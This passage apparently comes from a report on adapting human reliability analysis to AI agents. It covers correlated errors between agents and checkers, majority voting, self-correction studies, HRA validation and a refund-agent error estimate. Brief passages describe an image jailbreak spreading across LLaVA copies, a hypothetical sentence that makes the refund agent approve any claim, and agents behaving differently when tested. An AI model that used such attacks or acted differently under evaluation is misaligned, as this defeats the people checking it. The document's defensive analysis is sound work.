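Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of classifier, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

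Their formula shows why. If an agent and its checker each accept 20 percent of false claims, both accept 9.8 percent of them at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2 percent at 0.26, the correlation for a checker from the other family. But if that checker is slightly worse and accepts 25 percent of false claims, both accept 9.5 percent, which removes most of the benefit. A plant choosing between two checkers should therefore compare how often each misses the agent's actual errors, regardless of who made the checker.

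### Can a copy check its own model's work?

Using copies of a model to check its answers works when its errors are random. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google had one model, PaLM, solve each school math problem 40 times and took the most common final answer. This raised accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The 40 attempts used the same weights and prompt, so the whole gain came from random variation between runs.

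A vote can't correct an error that most copies make. The rough estimate that two copies of GPT-5 both fail on 42 percent of two-hour tasks corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67 between their failures. By Kohli's formula, any number of copies would then be worth at most 1.5 independent ones. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks in this range, so the correlation could be different for an agent that rarely fails.

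Asking a model to review answers can even make them less accurate. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for and correct errors in its own solutions to school mathematics problems, without outside information. Accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one round of review and to 89 percent after two, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

A fresh copy may be better at correcting errors than the agent that made them. In 2025 Ken Tsui put the same errors either in a model's own partial answer or in the user's message. Across 14 models, a model was on average about two thirds less likely to correct an error when it was in its own answer. Most of these models did not reason at length before answering, and adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. It therefore makes sense to give the work to a copy in a new context,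 as a document to check, rather than ask the original agent to review it in the same context.

A fresh copy of a model still has the same gaps in its knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Judges favoured models similar to themselves even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. These studies compare related models rather than copies, but a copy probably shares more of a model's wrong answers than a relative does.

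Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. After confirming that pumps A and B have different pressures, a tester separately asks each agent whether A's pressure is higher than B's and whether it is lower. An agent that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both agents accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose the two agents accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The tester can be sure of only those 6 shared errors. In the other 4 cases, at least one agent has swapped true and false, which the tester can't distinguish from a right answer. The test therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors, which is least informative for agents that often make this swap.

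### Three models and a voter

Aircraft and nuclear plants often use three parallel channels and act on what at least two report. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tried this with an agent that reads screenshots of a European Chemicals Agency web page and lists a substance's official hazard codes. Three models read the same saved pages for nine substances, ten times each, and the system kept every code that a majority reported.

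GPT-5 mini made no errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 runs and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures, but GPT-5 mini alone would have done slightly better. Voting is mainly useful when a plant's operators don't know which of their models is best.

The vote failed only once, because of the software around the models. A call to Gemini failed with a server error, so the system used the two remaining models and required them to agree. One of them had left out a code, so the final result omitted it too.

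The program that counts the votes can fail as well. If it fails with probability *v*, and the models outvote the right answer with probability *m*, the whole system fails with probability

$$v + (1 - v)\,m$$

Adding more models can reduce *m* but not *v*. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voter failed on 5 percent of demands, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

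Nine substances are too few to measure how the models' errors are related. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's came from three others. With so few substances, this lack of overlap would happen by chance four times out of seven. Tunctürk and colleagues also note that the substances' classifications are public, so some of the models' answers may have come from training data instead of the page.

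With three copies of one model, shared causes would matter much more than they did here. Suppose each copy fails 10 percent of the time and the voter is perfect. If the failures are independent, a majority fails 2.8 percent of the time. If half of each copy's failures have a cause that affects all three, a majority fails about 5.8 percent of the time. If all of them do, a majority fails 10 percent of the time.

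### Different methods and different evidence

Defenders of copies can reply that two workers with the same weights can still have different prompts, tools and sources of information, much as the same person can check a column of figures by adding it again from the bottom.

Changing the prompt helps if it changes the method. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, rewording the questions barely changed the correlation between judges, and asking the judges to reason first raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. But Kohli gave all nine judges the same new wording each time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each judge used a different approach.

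In 2023 Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta had a model draft short biographies, write questions to check the facts in them, answer the questions and revise the draft. A standard score for how many of the stated facts were correct rose from 55.9 to 71.4. The method worked better when the model answered the questions without the draft in its context, since it might otherwise have copied its own mistakes.

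Outside evidence can help where a model's knowledge is wrong. Also in 2023, Zhibin Gou and colleagues had ChatGPT check its answers by using a search engine and running programs. Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by about 7 percentage points, while self-correction without the tools helped little or made answers worse. Both studies used models that are now old, and current agents often run such checks unprompted, so the gain from adding them may now be smaller.

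Separate sources of evidence help only if they can fail independently. If two copies read the same stuck sensor, they will agree on the wrong water level however differently they reason, as with the tax firm that had a wrong figure from its client. A checker that compares the level with the flow in and out of the tank might notice the error. The three models in the hazard-code system also shared a source, so an error in the saved page would have reached all of them.

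A well-chosen combination of different models also helps. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how well each pair's answers compressed together in a single file, since texts with similar structure compress better together than apart. After correcting for the answers' length and characters, they picked the sets of five models whose answers differed most.

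On ten sets of test questions, a majority of these five models gave a wrong answer to 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally accurate groups not chosen for diversity. Correct answers rose from 71.6% to 72.4%, and the remaining questions had no majority. Eliminating about a tenth of the wrong answers is a modest gain, but the models were chosen without an answer key. When Tieman and Markou required four of the five models to agree, the diverse groups mostly left more questions unanswered. That could still be useful in a plant where an operator takes over the unanswered cases.

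### Errors that spread by messages

Copies can also fail together because one of them tells the others something false. Suppose an agent misreads a log and writes in a shared file that a valve is closed. Ten others read the file and act on it. This isn't a common-cause failure of their weights, because ten agents running a different model could have believed the file too. The copies also might not have made the same mistake if each had read the log itself.

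People also spread errors this way. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth. They were almost always right when alone, but when actors in the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, they went along with it about a third of the time.

Messages can also correct errors, so cutting all communication isn't the solution. Huang and colleagues tested copies of GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. When three copies read one another's solutions and revised their own over two rounds, they reached an accuracy of about 83 percent, compared with about 76 percent for a single answer. This process produced nine answers in total, and a simple vote among nine separate answers reached about 88 percent. The discussion probably removed some of the independence that made the vote work.

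Identical weights can make harmful messages spread further. In 2024 Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million copies of the open model LLaVA-1.5 exchanging text and pictures in pairs. They gave one copy a picture altered to make it produce harmful output and pass the picture on. Nearly all the copies were affected within about 30 rounds, because a picture that worked on one copy worked on all of them. Tieman and Markou mention the Hugging Face break-in as a warning about near-identical agents, but those agents also exchanged messages, so the incident doesn't show whether their similarity or their messages were responsible.

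An engineer can separate the effect of the copies being identical from the effect of their messages by running the same tasks twice, first with the copies isolated and then with their normal connections. Suppose two copies both fail the same 3 percent of tasks when isolated and the same 5 percent when connected. The 3 percent includes failures from shared weights, shared inputs and chance, and only a change to one of the copies or its evidence will reduce it much. The additional 2 percentage points come from the messages. The engineer can reduce that part by having the checking copy reach its own conclusion before it reads the other's.

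## Can an agent's error probability be calculated as an operator's is?

An analyst can use HRA to estimate an error probability for almost any task an operator might do. The accuracy of these estimates for people is worth checking before anyone applies the procedure to agents.

### How well does HRA predict real crews?

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) compared HRA predictions with the performance of the 14 crews at the Halden simulator. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail at each action needed in the simulated accidents. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

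Each accident had an ordinary version and a harder one. In one of the harder versions, the steam generators were running out of water, and the crew had to start emergency cooling when the level in two of the three fell below 12 percent. Two of the three gauges had stuck slightly above 12 percent, so the readings would never meet that condition. Seven of ten crews started the cooling too late.

The analysts' predictions for the same action differed by a factor of up to about 100 in one type of accident and about 10 in the other, even without the highest and lowest prediction for each action. No method consistently gave predictions that were too high or too low, so an analyst can't ensure a cautious estimate by choosing a particular method.

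Many teams underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest actions. In one scenario, a relief valve was leaking although its indicator showed it as closed, and no crew shut it off within five minutes. A team using ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, had predicted that crews would fail 2.5 percent of the time. It had assumed that crews with written procedures would not need to diagnose anything further.

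Two teams using SPAR-H classified the misleading gauges differently. One rated them as complexity, with a multiplier of at most 5, and the other as poor ergonomics, with a multiplier of up to 50. One of the teams also treated most of the tasks as pure action, which has a starting error probability one tenth of that for diagnosis. Together these choices can change an estimate about a hundredfold, and each had some support in the manual.

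All seven crews that had started the cooling too late still managed it before the core was damaged. Many of the teams making predictions had overestimated the chance that crews would fail at this later stage, partly because they used THERP's dependence formulas, in which one failure can never make the next less likely. The crews in the simulator, however, had gained time and new information.

In a follow-up study at an American plant's simulator, several teams used the same method (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*). *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that these teams' estimates differed by a factor of about ten or less for most actions, and that SPAR-H was the least consistent of the four methods compared. It attributes much of the disagreement to decisions that the methods leave to the analyst,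 such as how finely to divide a task or whether to give credit for recovery.

All nine teams correctly identified the easiest action, but according to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), their estimates of its error probability differed by a factor of about a thousand. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that specialists disagree about how often people fail under good conditions, which is the value a method like SPAR-H starts from.

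HRA still has some value despite these results. Taken together, the predictions mostly ranked the actions in the right order, and the NRC concluded that the methods lacked robustness but were not basically invalid. There were also too few simulator data to settle many of the disagreements. If none of 14 crews fails, for example, the true failure probability could plausibly be anywhere from one in 10,000 to 13 percent. *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) still describes a lack of validated models and data as an obstacle to accurate HRA.

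An analyst who used a SPAR-H worksheet for an agent would face the same choices. An outdated document returned by the agent's search tool could count as complexity, poor procedures or misleading displays, with multipliers from 5 to 50. With an agent, though, the analyst can measure the effect instead of judging which category applies.

### Building an estimate for a refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to process refunds. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order and the refund policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to staff. The analyst counts a run as failed if the agent pays the wrong amount, pays someone who isn't entitled to a refund or refuses someone who is. Passing a case to staff is not a failure, but the analyst counts these cases separately because an agent that passed every case to staff would never fail.

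The right outcome sometimes differs from the one in the written policy. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* describes intensive care nurses who sometimes gave an urgent medicine without a prescription because no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, and a system built from those rules might have blocked it. If the shop's staff routinely refund small purchases without a receipt, the analyst has to decide whether an agent that does the same has made an error.

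The scoring also has to be more accurate than the agent. If the agent fails in 0.4 percent of runs and the scorer wrongly rejects one in 500 correct runs, the measured failure rate will be about 0.6 percent.

Next, the analyst chooses conditions that vary in the shop's work and might cause errors, such as a long email thread or a search tool that returns last year's policy along with the current one. Every run uses a different past request, so the wording varies as it does in use. The analyst lengthens threads by adding unrelated messages to ordinary requests, because naturally long threads may come from harder disputes.

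With short threads and only the current policy, the agent fails on 20 of 5,000 requests, a nominal error probability of 0.4 percent. Long threads alone raise it to 1.2 percent, a multiplier of 3, and the old policy alone raises it to 2 percent, a multiplier of 5.

### Do the effects multiply?

If they do, the agent should fail on 0.4 × 3 × 5 = 6 percent of requests with both a long thread and an old policy. The analyst runs these as well:

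| Condition | Failures in 5,000 runs | Measured rate | SPAR-H product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Long thread | 60 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Old policy | 100 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Both | 1,200 | 24% | 6% |

The measured rate is four times the product, possibly because the agent tells the two policies apart by their dates. The many other dates in a long thread then make it easier to pick the wrong policy, whereas a long thread does little harm when there is only one policy to apply.

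The correction SPAR-H applies when several factors are adverse would not help, because it only lowers the estimate, here to 5.7 percent. Adding the effects, as IDHEAS-ECA does for some factors, gives 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.6 = 2.8 percent, which is even further off.

A simple ratio tests whether two effects multiply:

$$I = \frac{p_{\text{both}} \times p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{long}} \times p_{\text{old}}}$$

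*I* is 1 if they do. Here it is 0.24 × 0.004 / (0.012 × 0.02) = 4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.3 to 6.9, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference from 1. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 20 failures under good conditions, so extra runs under those conditions would improve precision most.

An interaction can also make the combined error rate lower than the product. If long threads and old policies mostly cause failures on the same difficult requests, the combined rate might be only 2.2 percent.

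When multiplying the separate effects of the conditions gives the wrong error rate for a combination, the analyst can measure that rate directly. Eight conditions, the number of factors in SPAR-H, give 256 combinations if each is either present or absent. Testing only the baseline, each condition alone and the 28 pairs takes 37 sets of runs, or 185,000 runs at 5,000 per set. This would miss an effect that appears only when three conditions coincide, but it is far more testing than anyone could do with operators. At Halden, 14 crews with four scenarios each could produce at most 56 runs.

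### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the shop wants to show that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests under good conditions. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

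The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. To claim an error probability of at most one in 1,000, the analyst therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If the agent fails once, the same claim requires about 4,700 runs, and if it fails twice, about 6,300.

Showing that an agent meets the failure rate of one in a million that Bye wants for nuclear process control would take three million runs without a failure. If each run took a minute, a thousand copies working in parallel could finish in about 50 hours. The main advantage of measuring agents is that they can provide this much evidence, which no group of operators could do in a lifetime.

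The bound applies only to the agent that the analyst tested, so if an engineer changes the prompt after a failure, the analyst has to start the count again. The bound also applies only to the kinds of request in the test, and only if the agent doesn't behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same few tasks are not. Suppose the agent always fails on 1 percent of the shop's requests and never on the rest. A tester who runs 100 randomly chosen requests 30 times each has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing every request that the agent fails on. All 3,000 runs would then succeed, and the bound of one in 1,000 would be ten times too low. With 3,000 different requests, the tester would almost certainly find some failures.

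For less extreme cases, the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges gives a rough correction. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, *T* tasks with *m* runs each are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T\,m}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

independent runs. With 100 requests, 30 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 194, and further repeats could never bring it above 200. Repeats are still useful for finding out whether a failure happens every time or only occasionally.

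Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size of their hazard-code study somewhere between 9, the number of substances, and 267, the number of usable runs. For GPT-5 mini, which made no errors, counting each substance once instead of counting every run raised the upper estimate of the failure probability from 3.6 percent to 33.5 percent.

Another option is to keep the usual estimate and widen its margin of error. Miller does this for groups of related questions in a report for Anthropic, according to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

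### Weighting failures by expected use

The refund agent now has four error rates, and the shop wants to know how often it will fail overall. This depends on how often each condition occurs, which software engineers call the operational profile. The table compares an ordinary month with the month after a policy change, when the search tool returns the old policy more often:

| Condition | Error rate | Ordinary month | After a policy change |
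|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4% | 80% of requests | 44% of requests |
| Long thread | 1.2% | 10% | 6% |
| Old policy | 2.0% | 8% | 44% |
| Both | 24% | 2% | 6% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **1.1%** | **2.6%** |

The agent's errors more than double even though the agent hasn't changed. In the ordinary month, nearly half of the errors come from the 2 percent of requests with both conditions. An analyst who relied on the product of 6 percent would estimate an overall rate of 0.7 percent, which is a third too low.

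Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build their method, HIP-LLM, around such a profile. It divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and then into subdomains, and weights each success rate by expected use. The weights can make a large difference. In their tests, GPT-4o answered 91 percent of yes-or-no reading questions correctly but only 55 percent of school reading questions, so it will be much more reliable for someone who mostly asks the first kind than for someone who mostly asks the second.

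HIP-LLM also accounts for disagreement about prior beliefs by reporting the range of estimates that a set of reasonable priors produces. Suppose one analyst's prior is equivalent to 100 earlier runs with 1 failure, and another's to 100 runs with 5 failures. After 100 real runs with 2 failures, their estimates are 1.5 and 3.5 percent. After 10,000 real runs with 200 failures, both are close to 2 percent. Readers can see from the range how much the estimate still depends on judgement, which they couldn't see from a single HRA estimate.

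The result can be a failure probability or the chance of completing a number of future tasks without failure. At the ordinary month's rate, the refund agent has about a 34 percent chance of handling 100 requests without an error. If the rate is uncertain, HIP-LLM includes that uncertainty in the forecast. Suppose the error rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2 percent. The average rate, 1.05 percent, gives a 35 percent chance of 100 successes, but averaging the forecasts for the two rates gives 52 percent.

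Subdomains in the same domain share evidence, which helps when one has few tests but can also mislead. Tunctürk and colleagues, who extended HIP-LLM to several models working together, found that none of their three models failed on substances with a single hazard code. Their upper estimates of the error probability for those substances still ranged from 7.6 to 13.7 percent, because the models' failures on other substances raised them. Sharing evidence this way is sensible if both kinds of failure have the same cause. Pooling the refund agent's short and long threads would overstate its error probability on the short ones.

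HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and doesn't depend on earlier ones, so it excludes workflows in which an agent's memory or tools link one task to the next. A refund agent that starts every request with an empty context might nearly meet this assumption, but one that learns from stored cases would not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also had no records of real use, so they used the sizes of four public test sets in place of the profile. The shop could use its own request log, as long as it updates the weights when customers or policies change.

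### Events that past requests can't reveal

Suppose a customer finds a sentence that makes the agent approve any claim and posts it online. The shop's error rate could jump within a day, and no number of runs on past requests would show how likely that is.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) addresses risks of this kind, though mainly on the scale of society. Probabilistic risk assessment, the broader method that uses HRA's error probabilities, normally calculates a system's failure probability from those of its parts. An engineer can do this for a power grid, with its generators, lines and transformers. But a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may also fail in a way that nobody had included in the analysis.

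They therefore have assessors trace the steps from an AI system's abilities to possible harm, and estimate the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. For the shop, an assessor might put the chance of a mass fraud at 1 to 10 percent a year and the loss at 10,000 to 100,000 dollars. The expected loss is between 100 and 10,000 dollars a year. Although this range is wide, even its low end would justify a daily payment limit that costs 50 dollars a year.

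Choosing a band still takes judgement. HRA teams with detailed descriptions of the same action often gave estimates that differed by a factor of ten or more, so two assessors could easily choose different bands for a fraud that has never happened. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions, which at least helps show why they disagree. The shop can use measured rates for everyday errors and keep the bands for events it can't sample.

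### Estimating the errors of people who supervise agents

Most proposals to extend HRA to systems containing AI are about the people in those systems. Skogstad and colleagues warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about a person who almost never acts but has to take over when something goes wrong. That person may gradually stop checking the system's decisions as they come to trust it, so an estimate that was right at first can become wrong even if the equipment stays the same. Skogstad and colleagues suggest that dynamic HRA, which simulates how a situation develops over time, might suit such systems better than a fixed worksheet. Explaining a past accident is easier than predicting one, because the analyst already knows what the AI did.

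Human Reliability proposes new factors, including how often the system needs a person to intervene, whether it shows how confident it is and how hard it is for a person to take over. These factors are sensible, but the paper gives no multipliers for them. Suppose an employee of the shop must approve every refund above 200 dollars. The agent may support a wrong decision with a convincing quotation from the old policy, so the reviewer could miss more of its errors than of a colleague's careless mistakes. The analyst can measure this by adding some of the agent's actual errors to the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer misses.

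### Can language models stand in for crews?

Running agents is much cheaper than hiring crews, which is a reason to have language models play the operators. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. For each crew, three agents played a senior, a middle-ranking and a junior member and exchanged messages as the accident unfolded. The researchers wanted to capture failures of teamwork, such as a junior operator staying silent, which methods built around one person's task tend to miss.

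In the simulation of Three Mile Island, the crew took 134.8 minutes to correct its diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the role instructions described how the historical operators tended to behave and the events followed the historical timeline. A moderator, also a language model, gave the agents hidden instructions when they departed from history, for example by recovering implausibly early. The simulation also lasted only about 150 minutes, so preventing early recovery would by itself push the delay towards the real figure. Even with this guidance, the simulations met only 43.5 percent of the tests of historical plausibility for Three Mile Island and 52.6 percent for Chernobyl.

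The language models' training data probably also included accounts of both accidents. All three agents in a crew used the same model, and giving them different role instructions may not reproduce the variety among the real crews at Halden, which differed widely in how they worked through the same scenario.

A convincing test would copy the design of the Halden study. Researchers would simulate crews without a moderator, in scenarios that no published report describes, and record the predicted failure rates before real crews faced the same scenarios. Until simulated crews pass such a test, researchers could use them to find scenarios worth trying with people, but an analyst has no grounds for putting their error rates into a risk calculation.

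### Which parts of HRA can an analyst reuse?

For the agent itself, most of the procedure carries over and hardly any of the numbers do:

| Part of HRA | What to keep | What to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Listing the steps and defining failure before estimating anything | Nothing, but add the points where a person takes over |
| Nominal values | Starting from the error rate under good conditions | Values such as 0.01 and 0.001, with a rate measured on the actual task |
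| Performance shaping factors | Searching systematically for conditions that cause errors | Factors that describe a human body or career |
| Multipliers | Comparing each condition with the baseline | All the published values, again for every model version |
| Multiplication | A first guess for combinations nobody has tested | The product, wherever a test shows an interaction |
| Dependence | Asking whether a checker will fail when the agent does | THERP's five weights, with measured joint failures |

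One of HRA's main attractions is that it can give estimates for situations nobody has observed, and measuring everything gives that up. An analyst can look up a value, though perhaps a rough one, for an operator in an accident that has never happened. No table of such values exists for agents, and one compiled from today's models would soon be out of date. The refund agent is easy to measure because the shop has thousands of old requests and can check the answers. For an agent that has to open a valve during a reactor accident, the analyst would need a simulator, and the estimate could be no better than the simulator's imitation of the plant.
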